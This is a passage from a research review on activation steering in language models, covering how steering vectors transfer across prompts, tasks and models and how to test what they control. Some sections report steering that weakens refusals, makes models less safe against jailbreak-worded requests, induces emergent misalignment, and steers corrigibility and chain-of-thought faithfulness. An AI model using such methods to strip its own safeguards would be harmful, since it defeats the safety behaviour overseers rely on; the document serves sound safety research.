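Tan and colleagues were the first to measure steerability question by question on a large scale. They built CAA vectors for 40 datasets of two-option questions, covering personality traits, political and religious views, moral philosophies, and attitudes relevant to AI risk, such as wanting power or accepting shutdown. They tested the vectors on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, which are small and old by 2026 standards.

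Results varied widely even on new questions from the same dataset. Most slopes clustered around a high median on the dataset about accepting a change to a neutral goal, but they formed two separate clusters on the dataset about preferring immediate rewards. On several datasets, nearly half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour.

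Tan and colleagues suspected that the answer labels partly explained why steering worked better on some questions than others. The options, labelled A and B, were statements in some datasets and Yes and No in others. The researchers had randomised which label went with the behaviour, so the contrast pairs didn't consistently favour either one. The vectors nevertheless steered much better towards some labels than others. Steering worked better on the neutral-goal dataset when the intended answer was B, and on a dataset about self-awareness when it was A. "Yes" tended to be easier to steer towards than "No", though this also varied. The labels explained much of the variation between questions on some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained on others.

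The slopes of 3, 3, −1 and −1 could come from such a bias if the intended answer is A on the first two questions and B on the other two. The vector then behaves as if it pushed towards the behaviour with a strength of 1 and towards the letter A with a strength of 2. The slope is 1 + 2 = 3 when the intended answer is A, and 1 − 2 = −1 when it is B.

This is a problem for the claim that subtraction cancels confounds. Balancing the pairs removes the letter from the vector, but the bias depends on how later layers process the vector once it is added. The bias may come from an interaction between letter and behaviour that averaging hides. Correcting for the model's general preference for one letter wouldn't help either, because that shifts the logit difference by the same amount at every coefficient and doesn't change the slope.

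This bias was also easy to find, because anyone can count the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. Biases that depend on a question's topic or tone would be harder to notice, and may account for some of the variation that the labels don't.

### Changing the prompt

To test whether steering vectors transfer between prompts, Tan and colleagues added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the user's question. For the dataset about believing that no humans are watching, the discouraging instruction told the model that it believed humans were watching. In two of the four tests, they extracted a vector from ordinary prompts and applied it to prompts with a user instruction. In the third, they extracted the vector from prompts with an encouraging system prompt and applied it to prompts with a discouraging user instruction. In the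 fourth, the system prompt was discouraging and the user instruction was encouraging.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original setting mostly stayed easy. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Rank correlation measures only the order of the datasets, so it can be high even if every vector loses half its effect. On average, the vectors lost some of their effect, particularly in Qwen, and a few datasets became much less steerable.

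Steering vectors tended to transfer better between prompts that made the unsteered model behave similarly. The gap in unsteered behaviour predicted transfer only weakly, with a rank correlation with relative steerability of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The pattern is still a problem, because people usually want to steer a model when it isn't already behaving as they would like. Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector fits this pattern, since it lost most of its effect when the model was instructed to be incorrigible.

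Datasets that were more steerable in one model also tended to be more steerable in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the changed ones. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Braun's finding about the agreement between differences suggests one reason why datasets differ in steerability, though it comes from a single model.

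### Changing the format and the questions

The free-text tests by Panickssery and colleagues are good evidence that the vectors work without the letters A and B. They are weaker evidence that the vectors work on new kinds of question, because they mostly reused held-out multiple-choice questions.

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) also made that change in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They wrote 540 questions meant to resemble what real users ask, 30 for each of nine behaviours in each of two formats. One format offered a choice without answer letters, such as whether to follow human instructions exactly or do what seems best. The other used open-ended questions, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. They steered the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat models with CAA vectors built from the usual multiple-choice datasets.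 The larger model then rated the answers for behaviour and coherence.

The vectors had worked on held-out questions from their own datasets, at coefficients of up to about 2 in the small model and 6 in the large one. They made no obvious difference on the new questions in either format, with at most a faint upward trend between coefficients of −2 and 2.

This is the most discouraging result for CAA at this grade of transfer, but the test could have missed real effects. Hao and colleagues averaged over all nine behaviours, so a few vectors could have transferred well without raising the average much. Their main score multiplied the behaviour rating by the coherence rating, so a loss of coherence could cancel a gain in the behaviour. They also didn't build vectors from the new questions, so we don't know whether anything could have steered the answers.

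Their sample-size experiment helps to separate overfitting from noise. They built vectors from 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and more pairs, and found that the gains levelled off at around 80 to 100 pairs. At a coefficient of 2, vectors from a single pair cut the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 31% in the small model and 60% in the large one. With 89 pairs, the small model's score was 4% above its baseline and the large model's was 8% below. Extra pairs made the vectors much less destructive, but vectors from large samples still showed no clear effect on the new questions. This fits the point that averaging only removes noise.

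A related method uses function vectors, each of which is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads while a model works through examples of a task. Adding a function vector can make the model do the task without examples. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) tested vectors built from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French, and multiple-choice questions. The researchers added these vectors to prompts that mixed three examples of the intended concept with two of English-to-French translation. Function vectors had the larger effect, but the effect of concept vectors, which use a different selection of heads, depended less on the format.

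### Changing the task

*Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* reported the early case of transfer from sycophancy to truthfulness in the Llama 2 base model, which has had no chat training. Panickssery and colleagues repeated the TruthfulQA test on the chat models later in 2023 and published the sizes of the effects. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.60 without steering, 0.62 with the sycophancy vector subtracted and 0.57 with it added. In the 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting the vector raised the average probability by 0.01, and adding the vector lowered it by 0.05.

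These effects are small, as Panickssery and colleagues said, and they varied across question categories. In the larger model, subtracting the vector gave a better score than adding it in 25 of the 32 categories, but in only 12 did subtracting improve on the unsteered model and adding make it worse. On questions about religion, the effect was reversed.

Still, two details suggest that the transfer is real. This version of the test offered two answers with randomised letters, so the stock phrase "The answer is, of course" can't explain the result. Subtracting the vector also lowered the same model's MMLU score from 0.63 to 0.58, while adding it raised the score to 0.64. A vector that only made the model better or worse at answering questions would have moved its scores on both tests in the same direction.

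Subbiah and colleagues tested whether steering vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhyming or the style of a tweet, transfer to new tasks. They built each vector from answers to short general questions, like what makes a good cup of coffee, then applied it while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct summarised documents and wrote emails. Many traits became weaker on the new tasks, more often in summaries than in emails. Writing in the second person and organising text under headers transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style was among the ten least effective vectors on the original questions but became much stronger on the new tasks.

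That reversal is a reason to be careful with the other results too. Subbiah and colleagues used one AI judge with a scale from 0 to 100 for the original questions, and another with a scale from −2 to 2 for the summaries and emails, so some of the apparent changes may come from the judges. It may also be easier to make a short summary look like a tweet than to make an explanation of the benefits of exercise look like one, in which case the task, rather than a better vector, would explain the improvement.

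### When the new setting decides the outcome

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of the vector from the difficulty of the setting more cleanly. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Nguyen and colleagues put a cue pointing to a wrong answer into multiple-choice questions and measured how often the model mentioned the cue in its reasoning. The four cues included the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor and a tip from an insider. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science) and BBH (reasoning problems).

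Steering reliably increased these mentions in only one of the three models, Gemma-3 12B. With the professor cue, the share of its answers that mentioned the cue rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 points on BBH and 6 points on GPQA. The GPQA figure is again a net change, since 22% of the answers began to mention the cue under steering and 16% stopped.

Next, they built a vector in each setting and tested it in all the others. The transferred vectors worked about as well as vectors built in the new setting, so their relative steerability would be close to 1. Across all three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated with the effect of the vector built in the new setting at 0.87 when the cue changed and 0.97 when the dataset changed. It correlated with its own effect in the original setting at only 0.11 and 0.22. Some vectors worked in a new setting despite having no effect in the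 one they came from.

The high correlations are partly an artefact, because Nguyen and colleagues compared transferred and native vectors on the same questions and against the same unsteered answers. When they used separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for datasets. They attribute the rest of the drop to noise in the smaller samples. That is plausible, but the result for datasets is still firmer than the one for cues. They also chose the layer separately for each setting, using a criterion they call weak, so some differences between settings may come from the choice of layer.

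The vector doesn't seem to have worked by drawing the model's attention to the cue, which would also have made the model follow it more. In Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, the share of answers that matched the cue went from 32% to 35%, while the share of those answers that didn't mention it fell from 31% to 5%. For this behaviour, the vector carried over well to new data, but most of the settings and models barely responded to steering. The ratio alone would therefore make the method look good, while the size of the effect alone would make the vectors look overfitted.

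### Carrying a result to other models

A steering vector normally works only on the model it was built from, because other models have different activations. Closely related models are an exception. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors built from the Llama 2 base model also steered the chat model, especially in layers 10 to 15. For other models, the test is whether the same method can produce a new vector that works as well as the one in the original study.

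*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. These methods replace an activation with one taken from a prompt containing examples. The paper did not test CAA. It used 11 simple word-pair tasks, such as finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. Steering counted as successful if the model's accuracy came close to what it reached with five examples in its prompt.

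| Method | At least half of the five-example accuracy | At least 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% of model and task combinations | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer found | 69% | 35% |

These figures show the methods at their best, since Da Silva and colleagues took the best result from their search over settings. Function vectors generally did better in models with chat training, whereas task vectors did worse. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters, but no clear pattern in architecture explained the failures.

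This result can be consistent with the finding of Tan and colleagues that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, because two models can rank behaviours in a similar order even if steering works much better in one of them. The methods also differ, and Tan and colleagues tested only two models, compared with 36 here. The safest reading is that the original settings for a steering method can't be relied on in a new model, even for an easy task.

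### Vectors from a single example

The hardest test of overfitting is to build a vector from one example and try it on other inputs. A researcher can optimise the vector step by step until the steered model gives a chosen answer a high probability. The vector has thousands of adjustable numbers and only one answer to fit, so success on that example is little evidence that it will work on others. With only one example, the researcher also can't average out its peculiarities.

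Suppose the score for the chosen answer depends on a behaviour coordinate with weight 1 and on a coordinate for the example's own wording with weight 2. The most efficient vector is (1, 2, 0), which raises the score by 1·1 + 2·2 = 5. In a second example, the weight of 2 belongs to a different wording coordinate, so the native vector is (1, 0, 2), which also raises that example's score by 5. The first vector raises the second example's score by only 1, so its relative steerability is 1/5 = 0.2. If a vector found from a single example does transfer well in a real model, subtraction and averaging can't be the reason, so the model must have a general direction strong enough to be found that way.

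There is some evidence that a steering vector can work far beyond the data it came from. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Dunefsky and Cohan, who introduced one-shot optimised vectors. Vectors that steered a model towards writing vulnerable code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. This result covers only one behaviour, so it doesn't show how often such transfer would happen with other behaviours, or whether some starting examples work much better than others.

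Hao and colleagues made a simpler single-example vector, without optimisation. They took the model's activations on a description of a behaviour, subtracted its activations on a description of the opposite, and used the result to steer answers to multiple-choice questions. The vector didn't transfer to the questions in the small Llama 3 model. In the large one it moved the answers in the intended direction, but as the coefficient grew, it damaged the text more quickly than vectors made from many pairs did.

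Nguyen and colleagues adapted the optimisation method to their sets of prompts with cues. One version optimised for a single target sentence, in which the model resolves to consider the hints in the problem without naming any particular hint. On MMLU in Gemma-3 12B, this version did about as well as the mean difference, and all four of their construction methods gained between 24 and 28 points. This shows that optimising a vector for specific words needn't tie it to those words. The single-example question remains open, because they optimised on many prompts and ran their transfer tests only with mean differences.

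### Transfer that goes further than intended

A vector that affects too much has also failed to isolate the behaviour. Tests that measure only the intended effect will not detect this, and researchers may even mistake it for good generalisation.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three things that steering should preserve: general abilities, behaviours closely related to the target, and those related behaviours when the prompts change. They tested vectors meant to stop chat models from refusing harmless requests. Most of these vectors also worked on a second set of harmless requests, and they largely preserved general knowledge and caution about harmful requests. But when harmful requests were worded to get around safety training, all four steered models were less safe than their unsteered versions, even though the researchers had built the vectors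 to preserve the models' caution. None of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed had included a test of this kind.

Cao and colleagues found a more dramatic case in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. Because both models received the same requests, the content of the requests cancelled exactly, leaving everything that fine-tuning had changed.

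The original model had given almost no harmful answers. When Cao and colleagues added this vector, it gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of harmful request they tested. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had broad effects too. The steered model's harmful answers contained less stray code than those of the fine-tuned model. So the vector transferred the harmful behaviour to new domains and omitted much of the original topic, which is close to what advocates of steering hope for with good behaviours.

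The vector may only have weakened the model's tendency to refuse, which would also produce high scores in every category because the benchmarks consisted of harmful requests. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusals. Without knowing how much a random vector of the same size would raise these scores, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from anything the model learned about insecure code.

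### How predictable transfer is

Nobody has found a reliable way to tell in advance which vectors will transfer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), for example, recorded predictions before testing function vectors on 12 tasks in six models. It predicted an accuracy of 35% to 55% for forming past tenses and 30% to 50% for plurals, but the results were between 82% and 100%. It also predicted that steering would fail at capitalising words and giving their first letter, and both predictions were wrong.

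They did find one useful predictor of how well steering works, which was how well the model could already do the task without it. The correlations were between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the model. This agrees with a weaker tendency that Tan and colleagues found, in which vectors transferred better between prompts where the model already behaved similarly. In both cases, steering seems to strengthen something the model was already inclined or able to do.

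There is fairly good evidence that steering vectors transfer to reworded prompts, at least for behaviours that are easy to steer. They also still have an effect when the answer options are removed, but on entirely new questions CAA vectors had no clear effect on average. Transfer to new tasks depends heavily on the behaviour. It was small for sycophancy and truthfulness, erratic for writing style, and nearly complete for mentioning cues in the one model that responded well. Knowing how steerable a dataset is in one model helps a little in predicting how steerable it will be in another, but not in predicting which questions will shift in the opposite direction to the one intended.

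The best predictor of transfer in any of these studies is how well a native vector, one built from data in the new setting, works there. This predictor has limited practical use because someone who has already built a native vector has little need for the transferred one.

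## Testing whether the effect belongs to the labelled direction

A steering vector that generalises to new questions may still work for reasons unrelated to the behaviour it is labelled with. Suppose that a model gives the sycophantic answer to 80% of a set of two-option questions, and that the user is wrong in all of them. Anything that slightly disrupted the model's activations would move the share of sycophantic answers towards 50%, which would raise the model's honesty score. A vector that made the model contradict whatever the user said would also raise the score, as would one that favoured the letter B if most of the honest answers were B. To distinguish between these explanations, evaluators replace the steering vector with other vectors and measure how much of the effect they reproduce.

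### Random vectors of the same length

The weakest comparison direction is a random vector scaled to the length of the steering vector. When Turner and colleagues tried this on GPT-2-XL in 2023, a random vector as long as "Anger" minus "Calm" made no visible difference to the completions. At ten times that length, the text drifted (the model started using female pronouns for Shrek) but stayed about as coherent as before. The anger vector at the same strength made the completions abusive, so the abuse didn't come from just any disturbance to the model.

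A steering vector can outperform random vectors even if its label is wrong. In a space with d coordinates, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given vector is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.025 for GPT-2-XL. Random vectors are therefore almost perpendicular to everything the model represents, and a vector for rudeness or for an answer letter would outperform them just as easily as a vector for anger.

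Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found vectors with this fault. They used descriptions of behaviour in social settings, which people had labelled as taboo, normal or expected, and built CAA vectors from prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters and tested the same vectors on new items. A vector that represents the judgement should push towards whichever letter now means "expected", but one that follows the letter should still push towards C.

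Averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the vectors mostly favoured the original letter rather than the intended meaning. With the original letters, they raised the score of the intended answer relative to its alternative by 4.63. Under the five other assignments, the shift towards the old letter was between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift towards the intended meaning was between −0.97 and 2.18. Gao and colleagues had subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length from all these figures, so this usual control did not remove the artefact.

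They also found that one component of the vector, chosen for its influence on the scores of the answer letters, kept 96.3% of the letter effect with only 15.4% of the vector's squared length. When they took the activations from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, the letter effect almost vanished.

Swapping letters across the contrast pairs is meant to prevent this, but the assignment in these pairs was fixed. The fault didn't appear in every case. The vectors followed the meaning on a dataset of everyday moral judgements, and the Qwen model did too in a further test that also varied the order of the options. Letters are unusually easy to reassign, though, and an evaluator who worries that a vector represents a tone of voice has no equally simple way to check.

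### Matching the disturbance and not the length

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Across dozens of prompts, Turner and colleagues found that the random vector changed next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. This strengthens their result, because the random vector still left the tone unchanged. In another model, the steering vector might disturb the model more than the random vector does, and could have a larger effect on tone for that reason alone.

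The usual measure of disturbance is KL divergence. If p(z) is the normal probability of token z and q(z) its probability under steering, then

KL = sum of p(z)·log(p(z)/q(z)) over all tokens

This is zero if nothing changes. Moving two equally likely tokens to about 71% and 29% gives a KL divergence of 0.1. For small interventions there is a useful approximation:

KL ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

Here c is the coefficient and v is the vector. F is the Fisher information, a square table of numbers that records how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to small changes in the activation. The product vᵀFv is a single number, which is large if a step along v changes the probabilities a lot. Suppose it is 0.8 for one vector and 0.008 for another of the same length. At a coefficient of 1, steering with them gives KL divergences of 0.4 and 0.004. To bring both to 0.1, the first needs a coefficient of 0.5 and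 the second a coefficient of 5.

The same reasoning shows what is left to compare once the KL divergence is fixed. Let g be the direction in which the score for the behaviour rises fastest. A small step changes the score by about c·(v·g), and substituting the coefficient that produces the chosen KL divergence gives

change in score ≈ √(2·KL) · (v·g)/√(vᵀFv)

Increasing v's length no longer helps, because the length cancels. The remaining quantity is the share of the vector's total disturbance that goes into the behaviour, which is what an evaluator wants to know.

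The measurement should use text unrelated to the behaviour. On related text, a vector would be penalised for its intended effect, since changing the answers also changes the probabilities. Using unrelated text also lets the evaluator set every coefficient before looking at any behavioural score. However, the match holds only for the kind of text and the number of tokens used in the measurement.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares steering methods at the same angle between the steered activation and the steering direction, which separates the effect of turning an activation from that of lengthening it. This helps compare methods that use the same direction, but for comparing different directions it has the same weakness as matching length, because the model may be far more sensitive to one direction than to another.

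### Comparing 960 vectors at the same KL divergence

*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, August 2026) is the most thorough comparison of this kind. They built a CAA vector against sycophancy for layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, then tested it and 960 comparison vectors, 320 of each of three kinds, on 128 questions. They gave every vector a coefficient that produced a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts. They fixed the tests and thresholds in advance.

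The first kind was plain random vectors. The second was random vectors confined to the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most, so the model is more likely to respond to them. For the third kind, they flipped the sign of each contrast pair's difference with a probability of one half and averaged the differences again. This keeps the texts and the method of construction, and is supposed to remove only the consistent link between the differences and the label.

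The steering vector raised the average logit difference by 4.23, which multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 70.

| Comparison vectors | 95th percentile of their effects | Number with a larger effect than the steering vector | Standard deviation of their cosine similarity with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 |
| Random within the main activation subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 |
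| Rebuilt with randomly flipped signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 |

The steering vector clearly beat the first two kinds but narrowly failed against the third. Four of the 320 effects in that comparison were larger than the steering vector's, which gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/(1 + 320) = 0.0156. This is above the threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set after correcting for the three comparisons.

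The plain random vectors had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the steering vector's. A random vector and its opposite are equally likely, so if reversing a vector reversed its effect, the average would be close to zero. Disturbing this model in a random direction must therefore tend to make it less sycophantic on these questions. Without comparison vectors, researchers would attribute that part of the effect to the labelled direction.

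Exact negation, which means subtracting the steering vector instead of adding it, directly tests whether the vector works by general disruption. If it does, subtracting it should have much the same effect as adding it. Here the negated vector changed the logit difference by −3.90. Half the sum of the two effects, 0.17, measures the part that is independent of sign, and half the gap between them, 4.07, measures the part that depends on it. Almost all of this vector's effect therefore depends on direction. However, negation can't detect an artefact of how the vector was constructed, because a vector for the letter A also has the opposite effect when subtracted.

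### Why flipping the signs leaves the vectors aligned

Randomly flipping the signs of the differences often fails to remove what they have in common. Suppose there are 100 pairs and all of them have the same difference, d. If the coin tosses keep 54 and flip 46, the average is 0.08·d. This vector is short, but it points in the same direction as the steering vector, so scaling it up to the required KL divergence reproduces the steering vector. If the tosses keep 46 and flip 54, the average is −0.08·d, which points the opposite way. About half of the comparison vectors would be copies of the steering vector, so it could not stand out from them.

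Real differences vary, so their flipped averages also contain a random mixture of everything else in the pairs. Both the part along the steering vector and the total length shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of pairs grows. Their ratio therefore stays about the same, and collecting more pairs doesn't help. Luo and colleagues call this ratio A:

A = typical size of a difference's component along the steering vector / typical length of a difference

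where "typical" means the root mean square over the pairs. A is 1 if all the differences lie along one line, and close to 0 if they have almost nothing in common. It also approximates the standard deviation of the cosine similarities in the last column of the table. For this vector A was 0.606, against a measured value of 0.577.

As a result, a quarter of the flipped vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the steering vector. The four that outperformed it had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were nearly the same vector. The problem also occurs at other layers. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and set of contrast pairs, all using models from two related Qwen series, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

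This makes the comparison hardest to pass on datasets whose pairs agree most, and Braun found that steering tends to work on those datasets. In Braun's most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, which implies an A of at least about 0.5. Anyone who uses flipped vectors should therefore report A alongside the p-value. They can compute A from the stored activations without running the model again.

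Among the 960 vectors, those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the steering vector had 73% of its effect on average, and those at about 0.7 had 91%. At −0.88 the figure was −80%. The sign of the similarity therefore matters, but a vector can differ a great deal from the labelled one and still have nearly as large an effect.

Matching on KL divergence may produce some of this. Suppose a vector has a component of 0.3 along the steering vector and the model mostly ignores the rest. Adding it then changes the model's output little, so the matching procedure gives it a larger coefficient, which restores much of the shared component. The vector would work mainly through that component, so its success would be weak evidence against the label. The figures also pool three kinds of vector that differ in other ways, and come from one behaviour and one layer of one model.

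### What the failed test means

To pass Luo and colleagues' full test, the steering vector had to beat all three kinds of comparison vector on both its average effect and its seventh-lowest effect out of 128, which checks the questions where it worked worst. Its seventh-lowest effect was −1.50, which failed all three comparisons. Judging by the p-values, about 97% of the plain random vectors did at least as well on this measure. That isn't very surprising, since a vector with a large effect on many questions has more room to go badly wrong on some, but it agrees with the anti-steerable inputs found in other studies.

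A vector has to pass all six comparisons, so failing shows only that the evidence was insufficient for at least one of them, and the vector may still be better than a random one. Nobody knows how often a good vector would fail the check on the worst questions. The comparison with flipped vectors also assumes that the sign of each pair's difference would be arbitrary if the label meant nothing.

Failing the test is informative only if some vectors can pass, so the researchers also tried one that should pass easily, built to make the model continue English text in French. It passed the full gate in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector meant to reduce toxic language passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but failed in Qwen3-14B.

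These results are encouraging, but the test had changed since the sycophancy vector failed it. The later version used more questions and more comparison vectors, and it flipped exactly eight differences in every block of 16 instead of tossing a coin for each one. Balanced flipping cancels anything that is the same in every pair. In the example with 100 identical differences, it would leave almost nothing of d, so these comparison vectors were probably less aligned with the steering vector and easier to beat. The French vector shows that a good vector can pass the later version, but this is weaker evidence about the earlier one. None of the three passes held when the assumption about signs was relaxed slightly.

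### Correcting the user or just disagreeing

The vector against sycophancy might only make the model say "No", because the positive answers in the contrast pairs began with "No" and the negative ones with "Yes". Sign flipping cannot separate honesty from the word "No" if the two always go together.

Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They applied the vectors to Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored the answers by the model's preference between complete responses and by the probability of a correct continuation. Steering raised the score for correcting a mistaken user in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of them it also lowered the score for agreeing with a user who was right, which would not have shown up if they had tested only mistaken users.

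The exception was Qwen3-14B on complete responses, but its success was limited to scores. The share of mistaken users it corrected fell from 79.7% to 78.1%, a difference of one fact out of 64.

They also tested the vector on a new set of true and false claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In Qwen3-14B, the logit difference moved in the intended direction and reversed when they negated the vector, but the number of correct answers didn't reliably improve. DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed on both measures. In Gemma-3-27B, the vector moved the average logit difference slightly in the wrong direction.

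Three people rated the free-text replies without knowing which vector had produced them. Under steering, DeepSeek-V2-Lite stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, and it did no worse with users who were right. Qwen3-14B improved by less than 2 points, or one fact. DeepSeek therefore improved more in free text, even though Qwen had the better scores and DeepSeek's had looked as if it was simply contradicting users. With 64 facts and replies cut off after 64 tokens, both results are weak evidence, but the mismatch is a good reason not to infer free-text behaviour from scores, or the reverse. Gao and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they retested the published CAA vectors on Llama 2. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the sycophantic answer's score on multiple choice but clearly increased sycophancy in free text.

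### Whether a direction has a single meaning

All these tests assume that there is a labelled direction to which the effect can belong. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can't identify one. If some component of the activation has no effect on the later layers, adding any amount of it to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect. In a toy model whose output doesn't depend on the second coordinate, steering with (2, 0, 0) has the same effect as steering with (2, 9, 0). Their proof covers small interventions, for which the response is roughly linear.

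The experiments covered five traits in two models. Adding a random perpendicular vector made almost no difference to the average result. Two vectors for sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, built by different methods, had a cosine similarity of −0.54 and still led to similar sentiment scores. But these comparisons are between one steered model and another, so two vectors that both did very little would also count as equivalent. It is reasonable to suspect this of the two sentiment vectors because they point in such different directions.

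*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) examines steering vectors using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many learned features. Many of these features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. If a steering vector encodes its concept, the matching feature should be prominent in the vector's breakdown. Across 950 concepts and four steering methods in Gemma-2-2B-IT, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. This is evidence against the vectors' labels, though the mismatch could also arise because the features are mislabelled.

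Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026) is a more direct challenge. The hypothesis is that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its activations. In a common version, a longer step in that direction means more of the concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts.

Hewitt tested both ideas with optimised vectors. One experiment produced a direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, only one at each of four coefficients. One of these tasks is writing with negative sentiment. In the other experiment, two vectors steer towards different tasks, but their sum steers towards a third task unrelated to either.

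A single steering vector can have different effects at different strengths. Suppose a later layer switches on one behaviour when a coordinate is between 3 and 5, and another when it is above 8. Adding a vector along that coordinate can then produce either behaviour, depending on the vector's strength. Real layers contain many such thresholds, and an optimiser can search for a direction that crosses the right ones at the right coefficients.

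One objection is that such vectors are unnatural, because someone has to search for them, whereas a mean difference comes from activations the model actually produces. Hewitt sees no reason to regard mean differences or sparse autoencoder features as more natural, since averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and optimised vectors steer better while damaging the text less. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that this may be possible.

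The objection is still partly right. The experiments show that such directions exist, and Hewitt acknowledges that other directions may be properly linear. The experiments don't show that an ordinary sycophancy vector becomes a vector for something else at twice the strength, but they do remove a reason to assume that it won't. Belrose's theorem about mean differences also depends on the model reading the concept linearly. An evaluator should therefore attach the label to a vector at a particular coefficient, and repeat the comparisons if the coefficient changes.

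### What steering costs elsewhere

Even a vector without confounds can affect other behaviour. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of a model that has to represent three independent concepts in two dimensions. Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, so strengthening one concept changes at least one of the others. A language model presumably represents many more concepts than the few thousand coordinates in an activation.

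Panickssery and colleagues tested whether steering reduced general performance on MMLU, using ten questions from each of its 57 subjects and reducing each question to two options. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. Adding or subtracting the vector for each of seven behaviours gave averages between 0.57 and 0.65. The researchers concluded that steering didn't significantly affect performance.

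With two options, however, guessing gives 0.50. Subtracting the hallucination vector, as someone would do to make the model more reliable, lowered its average from 0.63 to 0.57, so it lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Subtracting any of the other vectors except refusal lowered the average by 0.02 to 0.05. Some of these drops may reflect lower confidence rather than lost knowledge, because the measure is a probability, not the share of correct answers.

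In November 2024, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* warned that steering vectors tend to degrade performance, often severely, and that many studies either don't measure this or underestimate it. In 2025, Hao and colleagues reported such degradation on MMLU, both with strong steering and with vectors built from few pairs.

At the much gentler strength that Luo and colleagues used, human raters found all but one of 1,368 replies coherent. An AI judge counted how many replies were correct, relevant and suited to what the user had said. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, steering lowered the share from 92.2% to 85.9%, while the typical comparison vector at the same KL divergence left it at 89% to 91%. For Qwen3-14B, steering lowered it from 80.5% to 77.3%, while the typical comparison vector left it at about 81%. If these figures are right, the steering vectors harmed the answers more than vectors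 that disturbed neutral text equally. But the judge agreed poorly with the human raters, so the figures are only suggestive.

Stronger steering can produce a much larger KL divergence. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5, Luo and colleagues steered with directions learned by fine-tuning and kept increasing the strength. The scores moved further, but the model seldom changed its answers. Only one setting reached their minimum of 10% changed answers, and its KL divergence was 64.66, compared with about 0.1 in the main test.

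## Comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning on the same data

A steering vector can outperform random vectors and still be a poor way of using the contrast pairs it came from. Someone with a few hundred labelled answers could instead fine-tune the model on them or put some of them in the prompt. The claim that steering "generalises without overfitting" should therefore be tested against methods that use the same examples. If a vector keeps 60% of its effect on a new kind of question and a fine-tuned model keeps 80%, the vector has overfitted more.

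### What a fair comparison holds equal

Steering and fine-tuning should start from the same data, though they may use it differently. CAA uses both answers to every question, while ordinary fine-tuning only raises the probability of the answer it trains on. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) would be a closer comparison, because it trains the model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other.

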